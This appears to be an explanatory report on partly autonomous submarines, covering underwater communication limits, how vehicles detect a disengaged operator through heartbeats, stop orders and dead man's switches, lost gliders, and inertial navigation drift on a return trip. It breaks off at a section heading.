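# Should a partly autonomous submarine steer its own course when its operator disengages?

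## Partly autonomous submarines and how people direct them

A partly autonomous submarine is an underwater vehicle that a person directs for part of its voyage and onboard software directs for the rest. Most carry no crew. Scientists use them to map the seabed and to look under ice, energy companies use them to inspect pipelines, and navies have begun to order much larger ones. The operator is the person who directs the vehicle, whether from a ship, from shore or, if the vehicle is crewed, from on board. The link is the channel that carries commands and data between the operator and the vehicle. Disengagement means that the operator has stopped directing the vehicle, for any reason.

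A pilot on a ship might be watching live video and steering a vehicle eight kilometres in under floating ice, connected by a glass fibre about as thick as a hair. If the fibre breaks, the vehicle still works and has hours of charge left, but it cannot surface through the ice. Something has to determine whether it stays where it is, heads for the ship, heads for another patch of open water, or carries on with its survey.

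*Design of Nereid-UI* (Bowen, Yoerger and colleagues, 2014) describes a vehicle designed to work up to 20 kilometres from the ice edge and to keep a person in charge for as long as possible. If the fibre breaks, the operators steer by acoustic command instead. With few exceptions, the vehicle starts travelling by itself only if the acoustic link fails too.

*Cruise report HACON19* (Bünz and Ramirez-Llodra, 2019) records that in 2019 the vehicle built from this design lost contact 70 metres above the Arctic seabed after an electrical fault shut down its batteries. It sank and lay on the seabed for about 72 hours until a corroding wire released its weight. A rule about who may choose the course would not have helped, because such a rule matters only when the vehicle can still move and compute.

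### The vehicles, by who steers them

A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) receives power and commands through a cable, which also carries video back up. A pilot steers it the whole time. Xu, Irigoien and Alouini (2024), in *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean*, recommend ROVs for work that needs precise handling and an instant response. The cable also limits how far an ROV can travel. Under ice, conventional ROVs get only a few hundred metres from the ship or the ice edge, according to Bowen and colleagues.

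An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has no cable. Engineers load a mission before launch, and the software carries it out, adjusting to sensor readings. A glider is a slow type of AUV that sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy. Its small wings turn that motion into forward travel at a quarter to half a metre per second, for weeks or months. It surfaces now and then to send data by satellite and collect new instructions, so its operator is, by design, out of contact for most of the voyage.

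Hybrid submarines can be steered by a person or by their own software. (Xu and colleagues also use "hybrid" for a different kind of machine, one that swims and flies.) A hybrid carries its own batteries, so its cable only has to carry data and can be very thin. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *HROV Nereid Under Ice* describes a vehicle with a fibre 20 kilometres long and a quarter of a millimetre across, which the vehicle can release before finishing the mission or returning on its own. Hybrids are the clearest case for the question of who steers, because control passes between a person and software during a dive.

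Extra-large uncrewed submarines travel much further. In March 2026, Zita Ballinger Fletcher reported in *Military Times* that the US Navy had chosen the company Anduril to demonstrate one, the Dive-XL, which has a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles (about 3,700 kilometres). The programme's solicitation specified a vessel that could manoeuvre without GPS, dive below 200 metres and stay under for long periods. For most of such a voyage, neither a fibre nor an acoustic modem would reach the submarine's base.

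In a crewed submarine with an autopilot, the crew decide where to go and the autopilot holds the heading and depth they order. The operator sits a few metres from the controls, so the boat can lose direction if the operator is inattentive or incapacitated, without any cable breaking.

### Why a person cannot simply keep steering

On land or in the air, an engineer would use radio to keep a person in control, but sea water conducts electricity and absorbs radio waves. An ordinary Wi-Fi signal typically disappears within about ten centimetres, according to Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs*. Light works better, and Xu and colleagues put blue-green optical modems at up to 10 megabits per second over about 100 metres. Murky water greatly reduces this because, as *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) explains, absorption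 and scattering weaken the beam exponentially with distance.

Beyond that range only sound is left, and it is a poor substitute. It travels at about 1,500 metres per second in water, some 200,000 times slower than radio waves in air. *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026) lists this difference as one reason radio methods need substantial changes to work under water. Practical systems have between 1 and 100 kilohertz of bandwidth. In shallow water the signal also bounces off the surface and the bottom, and the echoes can arrive over more than a tenth of a second. At 300 bits per second, with the bits sent one after another, each bit lasts about three milliseconds, so its echoes can overlap the next thirty bits. Layers of water with different sound speeds, and clouds of bubbles near the surface, create shadow zones where the signal is lost completely.

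Vehicles make noise too. The thrusters that Bowen and colleagues first considered would have drowned out the acoustic modem at a range of 20 kilometres whenever the vehicle was moving, so the team had to design a slower, quieter thruster.

The table sets typical figures side by side. The last column is simple arithmetic for a photograph of one megabyte, ignoring errors and retransmission.

| Link | Range | Data rate | Time to send the photograph | Source of range and rate |
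|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre | 20 km | about 1 gigabit/s | under 0.01 seconds | Bowen and colleagues |
| Light | up to about 100 m | up to 10 megabit/s | 0.8 seconds | Xu and colleagues |
| Sound, short range | up to 1 km | up to 100 kilobit/s | 80 seconds | Xu and colleagues |
| Sound, 10 kHz modem | 5 km | 300 bit/s | 7.4 hours | Bowen and colleagues |
| Sound, 3.5 kHz modem | 20 km | 20 to 300 bit/s | 7.4 hours to 4.6 days | Bowen and colleagues |

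Published data rates for long-range sound differ a good deal. Xu and colleagues also list about 10 kilobits per second for distances of 5 to 100 kilometres, far above the rates in the bottom rows. But their discussion of the low frequencies that travel that far gives tens to hundreds of bits per second, and Hydro International gives a few hundred over tens of kilometres. For a vehicle far under ice, a few hundred bits per second is the safer figure to plan with.

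Then there is the delay. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) approximates it as distance divided by the speed of sound:

delay = 20,000 m ÷ 1,500 m/s ≈ 13.3 s one way

A question and its answer therefore take about 27 seconds, not counting the time to consider the question or transmit the message. (At 20 bits per second, a 200-bit status report adds another ten seconds.) A vehicle moving at one metre per second covers 27 metres while it waits. The vehicle that Bowen and colleagues designed has a forward-looking sonar with a range of 40 metres. If a wall of ice appeared at the limit of that range, the vehicle would be 13 metres from it when the quickest possible reply arrived from the ship. The operator would also have to answer without seeing the sonar picture, which is too big to send.

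An operator 20 kilometres away cannot steer a submarine around obstacles by hand, because a message sent by sound and its reply take about half a minute. Hydro International compares the situation to driving a rover on Mars. The delay matters much less for larger decisions. At one metre per second, the submarine needs about five and a half hours to travel the 20 kilometres home, so waiting half a minute to ask which way to go barely lengthens the trip. Slow sound is therefore a good reason to let software make quick corrections, but a weak reason to let it choose the destination. A better reason would be that the link has been lost or carries too little data for the operator to judge the scene.

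The acoustic link limits the operator even when it works. According to Hydro International, it can carry the vehicle's position, its status and the objects that its software has detected in the sonar data, but not the sonar images in real time. An operator who picks a route from this information is relying on the vehicle's interpretation of its surroundings. The article says that opponents of autonomy cite these limits to justify AUVs that do not adapt during a mission, because nobody can supervise the change. The article itself favours vehicles that interpret their own data and act on it, eventually with a human supervisor who holds a veto. However, the supervisor would have to send the veto over the same link and could not use it when the link fails.

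### Holding, routing and choosing the goal

"Steering" covers three different decisions, and much of the disagreement about submarines comes from running them together.

Holding means keeping a heading and depth that somebody has set. The software compares the measured heading with the ordered one many times a minute and moves the rudder or thrusters to correct any difference. Routing means choosing the path to a given place, such as whether to go around the shallow ridge or over it, and close under the ice or well below it. Choosing the goal means deciding where to go, or whether to go anywhere. In the case of the broken fibre, keeping level at 30 metres is holding, picking a path back to the ship is routing, and deciding to return to the ship rather than finish the survey is choosing the goal.

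The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) divides the work in much the same way. A vehicle management system, which includes the autopilot, carries out orders, and a planning system above it works out the sequence of actions. People set the high-level objectives and constraints, and the council thought they would have to do so even for highly autonomous systems.

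In this report, a vehicle steers its own course only when it chooses a new route or destination, because that is what people dispute. Hardly anyone objects to software that holds a heading, and an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) could not work without it.

The boundary is slightly blurred. A vehicle that swerves around a block of ice and then rejoins its planned line has briefly chosen its own path, though few people would call that a new course. But a long run of swerves, each one sensible, could leave the vehicle kilometres from where the operator expects it, so permission to avoid obstacles needs a limit on how far the vehicle may stray.

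An instruction given in advance can also make it unclear who is directing the vehicle. Suppose the operator programs it before launch to return to the ship if the link is silent for 30 minutes. No one is directing the vehicle when it turns back, but a person chose its destination the day before. If the software instead uses the remaining charge, the drift of the ice and the distance to other openings to select one that no person named, the software has chosen the destination, though the two manoeuvres could look the same from the ship.

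### What "autonomous" and "AI" mean for these vehicles

Vehicles called "autonomous" differ in which of these things they do. The National Research Council sorts autonomous systems into scripted, supervised and intelligent ones. A scripted system follows a plan fixed in advance and has no contact with people after launch. A supervised system automates some of the work while a person makes decisions and diagnoses faults over a link. In an intelligent system, the vehicle's own software makes those decisions and diagnoses faults. By this scheme, an AUV that follows a fixed list of waypoints for two days without contact is scripted, since it decides very little even though it is highly independent of people.

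The council made the same point by comparing a thermostat, which it rated 100 per cent autonomous at a very simple task, with a crewed fighter aircraft, which performs a complex mission with little autonomy beyond functions such as the autopilot. It concluded that no single number can describe how autonomous a system is, because each activity in a mission can have its own mix of human and machine control. For a submarine, this means assessing autonomy over the route and over the goal separately, and assessing both again for the hours after the link fails.

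Everyday usage is looser still. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Nereid Under Ice Vehicle* (2014) uses "autonomous" to mean little more than "without a cable". It says that if the tether broke, the vehicle would operate as a free-swimming autonomous vehicle, but then quotes one of the project's engineers as saying that human operators would pilot it back with a series of motion commands.

"AI" needs the same care. In these vehicles it can refer to at least four kinds of software:

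- A fixed script is a list of waypoints, depths and times. The vehicle goes where the list sends it.
- A rule-based executive picks among prepared behaviours when certain conditions hold, for example "if the fibre is dead and the acoustic modem works, hold position and wait". Engineers write every rule.
- A planner searches for a route, given a map, an energy budget and some constraints. People write the criteria, but the route itself may be one that no person has looked at.
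- A learned component gets its behaviour from training data. It may do something narrow, such as labelling objects in sonar images, or it may help choose what the vehicle does next.

How easily a person can predict what the submarine will do depends on the type of executive it uses. A finite state machine, a common rule-based executive, moves between listed states on listed triggers. *Advancing Shared and Multi-Agent Autonomy in Underwater Missions* (Grimaldi, Cernicchiaro and colleagues, 2025) describes it as clear, predictable and verifiable, but less suited to surroundings that change in unforeseen ways. Behaviour trees, which arrange conditions and actions in a branching structure, are more flexible, and some newer versions add branches during the mission. According to the paper, this makes it harder for users to predict what the vehicle will do.

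Their own system goes further and has a large language model select and switch the behaviour trees of two AUVs. The team reports 100 per cent mission validation, but also that the model was prone to hallucination when they removed the structured description of the robots and their surroundings. All of this happened in a simulator. The software reached the model, GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's online service, so a real vehicle under ice with a broken fibre would have lost both its pilot and its planner. An onboard model would avoid that problem, but somebody would still have to show that its choices were sound when no one could check them.

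None of this shows how the vehicles now at sea make decisions. Fletcher calls Australia's Ghost Sharks, a planned fleet of large uncrewed boats also from Anduril, AI submarines, but that label could cover anything from a learned sonar classifier to software that picks destinations. For the label to be useful, most deployed vehicles need to be checked individually to establish which decisions the software makes, which of these methods it uses, and whether either changes when the operator disengages.

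## What it means for an operator to disengage

An operator can stop directing a submarine for five quite different reasons, and the right response from the vehicle depends on which one applies.

- Planned handover: the operator deliberately passes control authority to the onboard software and expects it to carry on. (Control authority is the right, at a given moment, to have the vehicle obey one's steering commands.)
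- Loss of the link: the operator still wants to direct the vehicle, but commands or data no longer get through, in one direction or in both.
- Inattention: the link works and the operator is fit to act, but is looking at something else.
- Incapacity: the operator cannot act, for instance because of illness, injury or bad air in the cabin.
- An order to stop: the operator tells the vehicle to cease what it is doing.

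An uncrewed vehicle can detect that its operator has disengaged only from the messages on the link. A planned handover or an order to stop arrives as a message, while a broken fibre produces silence. Inattention and incapacity are harder to detect. If the ship's computer automatically sends a routine signal every minute, the signals keep coming while the operator sleeps.

One kind of disengagement can also turn into another. When a glider dives for six hours with its operator's agreement, that is a planned handover. If it still has no contact after eight hours, the link has probably failed, but the software can detect this only if someone has given it a schedule.

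### Why an order to stop is different from silence

Suppose an operator sees that the vehicle is about to run into a mooring line, orders it to stop, and then spends forty minutes discussing the problem with the ship's officers. If the software classes the order as "operator no longer directing", the order to stop will start the vehicle's routine for being alone. That routine may be to travel home, straight through the mooring line the operator was trying to avoid.

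The same thing can happen more slowly if the vehicle stops as ordered but a timer set to 30 minutes of silence then expires and sends it home. A stop order therefore has to override the timer and stay in force until the operator withdraws it or until a time limit that the operator attached to it runs out. The limit matters under ice, where a vehicle that stopped and then lost its link would otherwise wait until its battery was flat.

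"Stop" also needs a definition, since it could mean cutting the motors, holding position or ending the mission. *Analysis of causation of loss of communication with marine autonomous systems* (Brito, Smeed and Griffiths, 2014) reports that on propelled vehicles such as Remus and Autosub, an abort command sent by sound typically makes the vehicle drop a weight. In open water that brings the vehicle to the surface, but under ice it would press the vehicle against the underside of the ice. Standard gliders had no such command at the time, so a support ship could not order a glider to surface.

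The IEEE AUV Competition's *Safety Requirements* require each team's vehicle to have a kill switch that a person can trigger remotely. Separately, the vehicle must stop all autonomous movement if it has no radio contact for 60 seconds. Both mechanisms shut the vehicle down, but only the kill switch needs a working link and a human decision. The 60-second limit would suit a vehicle on the surface or one towing a floating aerial, but a fully submerged vehicle would trip the timer on any dive longer than a minute.

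Stop orders can also be lost. The vehicle therefore usually acknowledges the order, and the operator repeats it until the acknowledgement arrives. This exchange takes at least 27 seconds at a range of 20 kilometres, and the operator has to assume meanwhile that the vehicle is still moving.

### How a vehicle works out that it is alone

Engineers usually detect silence with a heartbeat, a short message that means little more than "I am here". The vehicle restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, equivalent to a certain number of missed heartbeats, the software treats the operator as absent.

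*pDeadManPost* (Benjamin, 2018) documents a small program of this kind for marine vehicles. The default limit is 10 seconds, but users can change it, and the manual gives examples of 60 and 120 seconds. Suggested uses include sounding an alarm on shore when a vehicle has been out of contact for too long, and making a surface vehicle hold its position when it loses contact with shore.

The program checks only that a message has arrived, not what it contains or who sent it, so a heartbeat shows that some part of the link works but not whether a person is paying attention. The check also covers only one direction, so if the operator's messages reach the vehicle but the vehicle's replies are lost, the timer never expires and the operator is steering without reports from the vehicle. One fix is to count a heartbeat only if it acknowledges the vehicle's latest report.

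When contact returns, the operator may find the vehicle already on its way home and have to take back control explicitly. By default, Benjamin's program issues its instruction, such as "return", once, whether or not more heartbeats follow. In another mode, it repeats the instruction until a heartbeat arrives, but the heartbeat only stops the repetition and doesn't cancel the instruction.

The difficult choice is the time limit. Take a vehicle that should receive one heartbeat a minute, and assume that 30 per cent of them go missing, each independently of the others:

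three misses in a row: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

six misses in a row: 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07%

A limit of three misses is reached after three minutes, and a limit of six after six minutes. A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 540 metres in six minutes.

The 2.7 per cent chance applies to any three messages in a row, so a false alarm is much more likely over a long dive, which contains hundreds of messages. A false alarm occurs when the timer runs out although the operator is at the controls and a later message will get through. If p is the share of messages lost and k is the number of consecutive misses that triggers the timer, the average number of messages up to the first false alarm is (1/pᵏ − 1) ÷ (1 − p).

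| Misses before the timer acts | Delay | Distance at 1.5 m/s | Chance for any one run of messages | Average time to first false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 minutes | 270 m | 2.7% | 51 minutes |
| 6 | 6 minutes | 540 m | 0.07% | 33 hours |
| 9 | 9 minutes | 810 m | 0.002% | 50 days |

On these numbers, a limit of three would interrupt nearly every dive. Six looks reasonable for a dive of a few hours, although a ten-hour dive would still have about a one-in-four chance of a false alarm.

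The table is too optimistic because real losses come in clusters. A vehicle that enters a shadow zone or passes behind a ridge misses one message after another for the same reason. Suppose that 30 per cent of messages still go missing overall, but that after each miss the next message has a 90 per cent chance of failing too. The probability of six misses in a row becomes 0.3 × 0.9⁵, or about 18 per cent, which is more than 200 times the earlier figure. The timer would then go off roughly once an hour.

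Waiting longer also helps much less when losses are clustered. Raising the limit from six misses to twelve does not quite halve the false alarms, whereas with independent losses it makes them more than a thousand times rarer. The average loss rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing the limit. Engineers need to measure how long outages last in the waters where the vehicle will work.

### Gliders that fell silent

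Operators sometimes lose contact with a vehicle permanently. Brito and colleagues studied why operators lose contact with gliders, using records of 205 missions that 12 European institutes carried out from 2008 to 2010 and of 65 incidents at six operating centres. An earlier analysis of the same missions estimated a 59 per cent chance that a technical failure would cut short a shallow-water glider's 30-day mission, and a 50 per cent chance for a deep glider's 90-day mission.

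The paper lists ten lost gliders. The suspected cause was a satellite link failure for three, a power or battery failure for two, a command error for one and a collision with a ship for one. Nobody knows what happened to the other three. Two of the ten disappeared in October 2011 and February 2012, after the period the mission records cover, so dividing ten by 205 would not give a loss rate.

The team proposes using a probability tree to diagnose a silence. Its first level has three branches: the glider is on the surface with a communication fault, it is on the surface and has not tried to call, or it is still under water. Experts assign these branches probabilities that add up to one, then divide each branch into more specific causes and multiply the probabilities along each path. The probabilities are expert judgements, but the method stops investigators from settling on the first explanation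 they think of. The team found that investigators had blamed the battery for one fault that was really a leak.

They describe two inquiries in detail. One concerned the glider SG531, which a team sent in October 2011 to monitor the water near an erupting undersea volcano in the Canary Islands. An engineer had replaced its modem in July, and the team changed its antenna the day before launch after more communication trouble. The glider sent its last message about a day after launch. A visual search the next day and an acoustic search three days after that found nothing. The panel judged modem failure the most likely cause, but gave it a probability of only 0.46.

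The loss of SG522 in Antarctic waters is more instructive here because its pilot cut off contact by accident. Sea ice was drifting towards the glider, so after dive 156 the pilot sent a new command file to keep it clear. One setting made the glider surface fully only on alternate dives and finish the others five metres down. Another made it call by satellite only on every second dive. Both were sensible precautions, but the glider surfaced on odd-numbered dives and called on even-numbered ones, so it made every call from under water, where the signal could not get out. The panel had no doubt that this was the cause.

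SG522 was still executing its commands, and its pilot still intended to direct it, but from shore its silence looked the same as a modem failure. Brito and colleagues recommend simulators that would let pilots test a command file before sending it, and some vehicles already have software that checks for dangerous combinations of settings.

They also pass on a suggestion for a timer that would make a glider surface and call after a set period without contact. The Slocum, a rival model, already had this as standard. Such a timer would probably have put SG522 back in touch with its pilot, though it might also have sent the glider up into the ice the pilot was trying to avoid. It would not have helped SG531 if the modem was dead.

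A second communication channel helps only if the same fault cannot disable both. A Slocum glider called Willy, deployed north of Mallorca in February 2008, had two satellite systems and a GPS receiver. A leak destroyed all of them, and Willy turned up on a Corsican beach in June after about four months of silence, according to the paper. In the first hour, no threshold of missed messages could have distinguished that silence from a temporary outage.

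### Checking on a pilot who is on board

A crewed submersible can check whether its pilot is still engaged by requiring a regular response. U-Boat Worx's *Designed to return to the surface* (2017) describes a dead man's switch that the pilot must acknowledge every 10 minutes. If the pilot does not, the submersible automatically starts to ascend. The company's boats are slightly buoyant and rise when the thrusters are idle, so the switch matters most when something is still holding the boat down.

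The Iranian Classification Society, which sets technical standards for vessels, requires a similar device. Under its *Design Principles*, a submersible must blow its diving tanks (fill them with air so that it rises) unless someone operates a dead man's handle at the end of a "safety interval", whose length the rule does not specify. The tanks must also blow if the boat exceeds its maximum permitted depth, which would protect a boat that sank too deep with an unconscious pilot before the interval ended. The whole device must switch itself off while the hatch for divers is open, when a false alarm could carry the boat away from the people outside.

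Triton Submarines, another manufacturer, relies mainly on people at the surface. Its *Safety Fact Sheet* requires the pilot and a surface officer to check in at least every 15 minutes, and the dive must end if they miss two checks in a row. On the deepest-diving models, the surface team can then send a command that releases the drop weights. If a pilot collapsed just after a successful check, half an hour could pass before anyone had to act, compared with at most 10 minutes with the automatic switch. However, a surface officer can use judgement and listen over the underwater telephone for the sound of thrusters or pumps. If the telephone has failed, the release command needs another working channel to reach the boat. Electromagnets hold the weights in place, so a complete loss of power drops them without any command.

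Some submarines carry a dead man's switch that releases a distress beacon when the pilot stops responding to a regular test, according to a Marine Technology News article written during the search for the submersible Titan. The switch is designed on the assumption that the crew is incapacitated. It only signals for help and does not move the boat.

All these checks take minutes to detect a problem. Small motorboats have a faster method, the engine cut-off lanyard, which the U.S. Coast Guard describes as a cord between the engine switch and the operator's clothing or life jacket. If the operator falls away from the controls, the engine stops at once. The cord detects only that kind of absence, so it wouldn't stop the engine if a submersible pilot lost consciousness while strapped into the seat.

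A regular prompt detects incapacity fairly well but inattention badly. A pilot can keep pressing a button every 10 minutes out of habit long after they have stopped watching the instruments, and a passenger could press it too. Asking the pilot to enter the current depth would test attention better, because the answer changes and the pilot has to look for it. But the question is also a distraction, and a competent pilot might reasonably ignore it at a busy moment. Reliable automation makes inattention worse by giving the pilot less to watch. The prompt is best used to detect a pilot who cannot respond, and software should not treat a pressed button as proof of good supervision.

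### When the controlling ship is lost

A link can also go silent because the ship at the other end has been lost. In October 2026 the *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts became the first US carrier group to deploy with an uncrewed surface vessel. A month later, in *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, the defence publisher Shephard asked what happens to such craft if the ship controlling them is lost. The article quotes Admiral Daryl Caudle, the navy's most senior officer, on how much harder it is to use uncrewed systems across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific than on land in Ukraine.

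The navy's vessel travels on the surface, where radio works. A submarine in the same group might be hours from its next scheduled contact when the ship sank, and even then it would detect only a missed call. The operator may be dead or in a lifeboat, and an instruction to return to the ship would send the submarine to a ship that was no longer there.

Silence alone does not show that an operator has disengaged. Warships sometimes stop transmitting so that an enemy cannot locate them by their signals, and an enemy can also jam the link. A longer timer would not distinguish these cases from disengagement, since a ship may stay quiet for days. The submarine would need a message from someone else who is entitled to take over, and a way to check that entitlement. Benjamin's program could not make that check, because it accepts any incoming message as a sign that the operator is still there.

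The navy would therefore have to decide before the submarine sailed which ship or shore station would take over next, how long it must wait, and how it would prove its identity. It would also need a rule in case the first ship turns out to be afloat and starts transmitting again, because two operators could then be sending orders to the same submarine, each with good reason to think the other had no authority.

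## Inertial navigation and how far the vehicle can trust its position

An instruction to return to the ship is useful only if the submarine can work out where it is and where the ship has gone. Satellite navigation does not work under water, so a submerged vehicle uses dead reckoning, which estimates its current position from a known starting point and its speed and heading since then. Vehicles that travel far usually do this with an inertial navigation system (INS), in which software computes position from gyroscope and accelerometer readings without any outside signal.

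An INS keeps working if the fibre breaks or the operator collapses, but its position error continues to grow. After a few hours, the error can be much larger than the opening in the ice that the vehicle is trying to reach.

### From acceleration to position

Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, describes the most common type, whose sensors sit rigidly in the vehicle and turn with it. The software needs a starting position, velocity and orientation, which it normally gets at the surface. It then repeats four steps, 100 times a second on the research vehicle in *ResAlignNet* (2025):

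1. Three gyroscopes measure how fast the vehicle is turning about each of its axes, and the software adds up the turns to update the orientation.
2. Three accelerometers measure acceleration along the same axes. The software uses the orientation to convert the readings into north, east and vertical components.
3. It subtracts gravity, which the accelerometers register even when the vehicle is at rest.
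4. It adds up the remaining acceleration over time to get velocity, then adds up the velocity to get position.

If a vehicle accelerates at 0.1 metres per second squared for ten seconds, it reaches one metre per second. While it holds that speed, the horizontal accelerometers read zero, and the software adds a metre to the distance travelled every second. If the true speed is only 0.99 metres per second, the estimated position will be wrong by 36 metres after an hour, and the accelerometer readings will not show the error.

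### Why the errors grow

A small constant error in an accelerometer is called its bias. Because the software adds up the readings twice, the effect on position grows with the square of the time:

position error = ½ × bias × time²

With a bias of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, the position error is 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. Over five and a half hours, the formula would give an error of about 200 kilometres.

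The real error stays far smaller because the Earth is round. USAFA's *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a course text from the US Air Force Academy, explains the mechanism. As the vehicle travels, the software has to keep tilting its computed horizontal to follow the Earth's curve. If it computes a false movement to the north, it tilts the horizontal too far, and part of gravity then appears in the calculation as an acceleration to the south. The error slows down, swings back and overshoots, like a pendulum. Engineers call this the Schuler oscillation, and its period depends only on the Earth's radius and gravity:

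period = 2π × √(radius ÷ gravity) ≈ 84.4 minutes

For the bias above, the error swings between zero and about 1.3 kilometres. The short formula is therefore accurate for about the first ten minutes but badly wrong after an hour. The course text recommends that drift tests last at least 85 minutes, since a shorter test might end while the error is falling back towards zero and so understate the INS's drift.

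Gyroscope errors do more damage. They tilt the computed horizontal, so the software subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction. A tilt of 0.05 degrees leaves a false horizontal acceleration of 0.0086 metres per second squared, which produces an error of 3.9 metres in 30 seconds. (Woodman prints 7.7 metres for this example, apparently because he left out the half in his own formula.)

Woodman left a 30-gram motion sensor stationary on a bench and calculated its position from 500 one-minute recordings. The computed position drifted by 153 metres on average, less than two metres of it vertically. Removing the accelerometer noise from the data barely changed the result, so nearly all the error came from the gyroscopes.

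Submarines that navigate by INS carry far better gyroscopes. Woodman's comparison lists a laser gyroscope with a bias stable to 0.0035 degrees an hour, against as much as 70 degrees an hour for a miniature one. Even a very small steady drift still accumulates, because the Schuler oscillation does not cancel it. One degree along the Earth's surface is about 111 kilometres, so a gyroscope that drifts by 0.01 degrees an hour adds roughly 1.1 kilometres of error every hour, in addition to the 84-minute oscillation. This is an approximation, because the error depends on which of the three gyroscopes is drifting, and the Earth's rotation changes the pattern over a day.

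Depth is the exception, because a pressure sensor measures it directly. A submarine's depth reading can be correct even when the submarine is kilometres from its computed position.

### Four ways to correct the drift

An INS is usually paired with a Doppler velocity log (DVL), a sonar that sends beams to the seabed and measures the change in frequency of the echoes. *AI-Aided Advancements in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes this combination as the prevailing design for AUVs. The DVL measures speed directly, so the software no longer has to rely on a long sum of accelerations. But the DVL does not measure position, so it slows the growth of the position error and cannot remove error that has already built up.

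A DVL needs a surface within range. The two that Bowen and colleagues fitted to their under-ice vehicle, one pointing down and one pointing up, reach about 200 metres. In the middle of a deep ocean, the bottom and the ice may both be out of range. The DVL can then measure speed through the water but cannot detect a current, and a current of only 0.1 metres per second would carry the vehicle two kilometres off course in five and a half hours. The DVL must also be aligned with the gyroscopes. If it is a fraction of a degree off, the software will record every movement in slightly the wrong direction. *ResAlignNet* is an attempt to measure that angle from sailing data with a neural network.

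Acoustic ranging can give the vehicle a position. The vehicle measures how long a sound takes to arrive from a ship or a beacon and multiplies that time by the speed of sound to get its distance. One distance places it somewhere on a circle, so it needs ranges from several beacons or from several points along its route. To time the sound, it needs either a reply to its own signal or a clock that agrees with the ship's. A clock that gains one part in a million is 20 milliseconds off after five and a half hours, which makes the range wrong by 30 metres. Bowen and colleagues used an atomic clock.

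At 20 kilometres, being half a per cent off in the assumed speed of sound adds another 100 metres of error. A more serious weakness is that their vehicle measures ranges with the same modems that carry its messages. In a shadow zone, it would lose contact with its operator and its outside position fixes at the same time.

The third method compares the seabed with a map. One common version keeps thousands of guesses about the vehicle's position, moves them all according to the INS, and compares the depth sonar measures with the map's depth at each guess. It discards poor matches, and over varied ground the remaining guesses gather in one place. Over a flat plain, every guess fits equally well, so the method can't narrow them down. *Advances in Terrain Aided Navigation for Underwater Vehicles* treats map databases as essential to success and discusses corrections for the tide, which changes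 the measured depth even when the vehicle is still. The method can't work under an unsurveyed ice shelf because it has no map to use.

Finally, a vehicle can surface and take a satellite fix, good to a few metres. It needs open water, a working aerial and enough charge for the climb. The climb from great depth takes time, and the vehicle drifts with the current while the seabed is out of the DVL's range, both on the way up and on the way down. The fix therefore gives the vehicle's position at the surface more accurately than its earlier positions or its position when it returns to the bottom. A vehicle under ice cannot use this method.

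### A return trip of 20 kilometres

At one metre per second, a vehicle needs about 5.6 hours to travel 20 kilometres back to its ship. The table shows the separate effect of each error over that distance, calculated from the errors in the second column.

| How the vehicle navigates | Error | Calculation | Miss after 20 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| INS alone | gyroscope drift of 0.01° an hour | 0.01 × 111 km × 5.6 | about 6 km |
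| INS, with DVL on the seabed | heading wrong by 0.1° | 20,000 m × sin 0.1° | 35 m to one side |
| INS, with DVL on the seabed | speed wrong by 0.5% | 20,000 m × 0.005 | 100 m short or long |
| INS, with DVL on the water | current of 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s × 20,000 s | 2 km |
| INS, with DVL on the ice | ice turns 5° unseen | 2 × 20,000 m × sin 2.5° | 1.7 km |

How much a position error matters depends on whether the vehicle can correct it on arrival. Bowen and colleagues planned to hang two acoustic beacons from the ship to give position fixes to a vehicle within a range of about one kilometre. A vehicle that arrived 100 metres off would detect the beacons and correct its position, but one that arrived six kilometres off would be out of range.

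The heading error of 0.1 degrees is the accuracy Bowen and colleagues give for their gyrocompass, but that accuracy is harder to achieve at high latitudes. A gyrocompass finds north by sensing the Earth's rotation, and the horizontal part of that rotation shrinks towards the poles. An instrument accurate to 0.1 degrees at the equator would be accurate only to about 0.6 degrees at 80 degrees north, and the sideways miss would grow from 35 metres to 200 metres.

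Random noise in the DVL matters much less than a constant error. *DVL-DeepONet* (2026) gives the nominal noise of one DVL as 0.02 metres per second, with one reading a second. If each reading is independently wrong by about that much, the errors mostly cancel, and the position error after 20,000 readings is less than three metres. The same paper tests its method with a constant speed error of 0.7 per cent, which would add up to 140 metres over 20 kilometres.

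Measured results are worse than the DVL rows suggest. *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization*, published in November 2026, compares an ordinary DVL with a neural network that stands in for it and reports an average drift of about 100 metres an hour for both, or 5 to 10 per cent of the distance travelled. For the return trip, the hourly rate gives an error of 560 metres, while the percentage gives one to two kilometres. The estimates differ because the test vehicle was slow, at roughly 0.3 to 0.6 metres per second if both figures are right. Distance is the better guide for a DVL with a constant speed or heading error, so the larger estimate is the one to plan with.

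The missions in that trial lasted only about 15 minutes, so the team scaled up the results to get the hourly rate. Other trials would do well to copy the team's use of the largest error during each mission instead of the error at the end, because a vehicle that runs in a box or repeats its track can finish close to the right place by luck. Jalving, Gade and colleagues (2004) explain in *DVL Velocity Aiding in the HUGIN 1000 Integrated Inertial Navigation System* that slow-changing DVL errors add up along a straight line but tend to cancel in a lawn-mower pattern, where the vehicle travels up and down in parallel lines. Survey missions use that pattern, but a vehicle returning to its ship travels in a straight line, so a good record in surveys is weak evidence that it can find its way home.

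*NAViLoss* (2026), a recent paper on neural networks, tests how well software removes artificial errors added to recorded DVL speeds. It uses data from the University of Haifa's vehicle Snapir in stretches of about 400 seconds and, as is common in the field, treats the recorded speeds as the truth. This is a fair test of the software, but the method would reproduce any constant error in the original DVL.

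### When the ice is the reference

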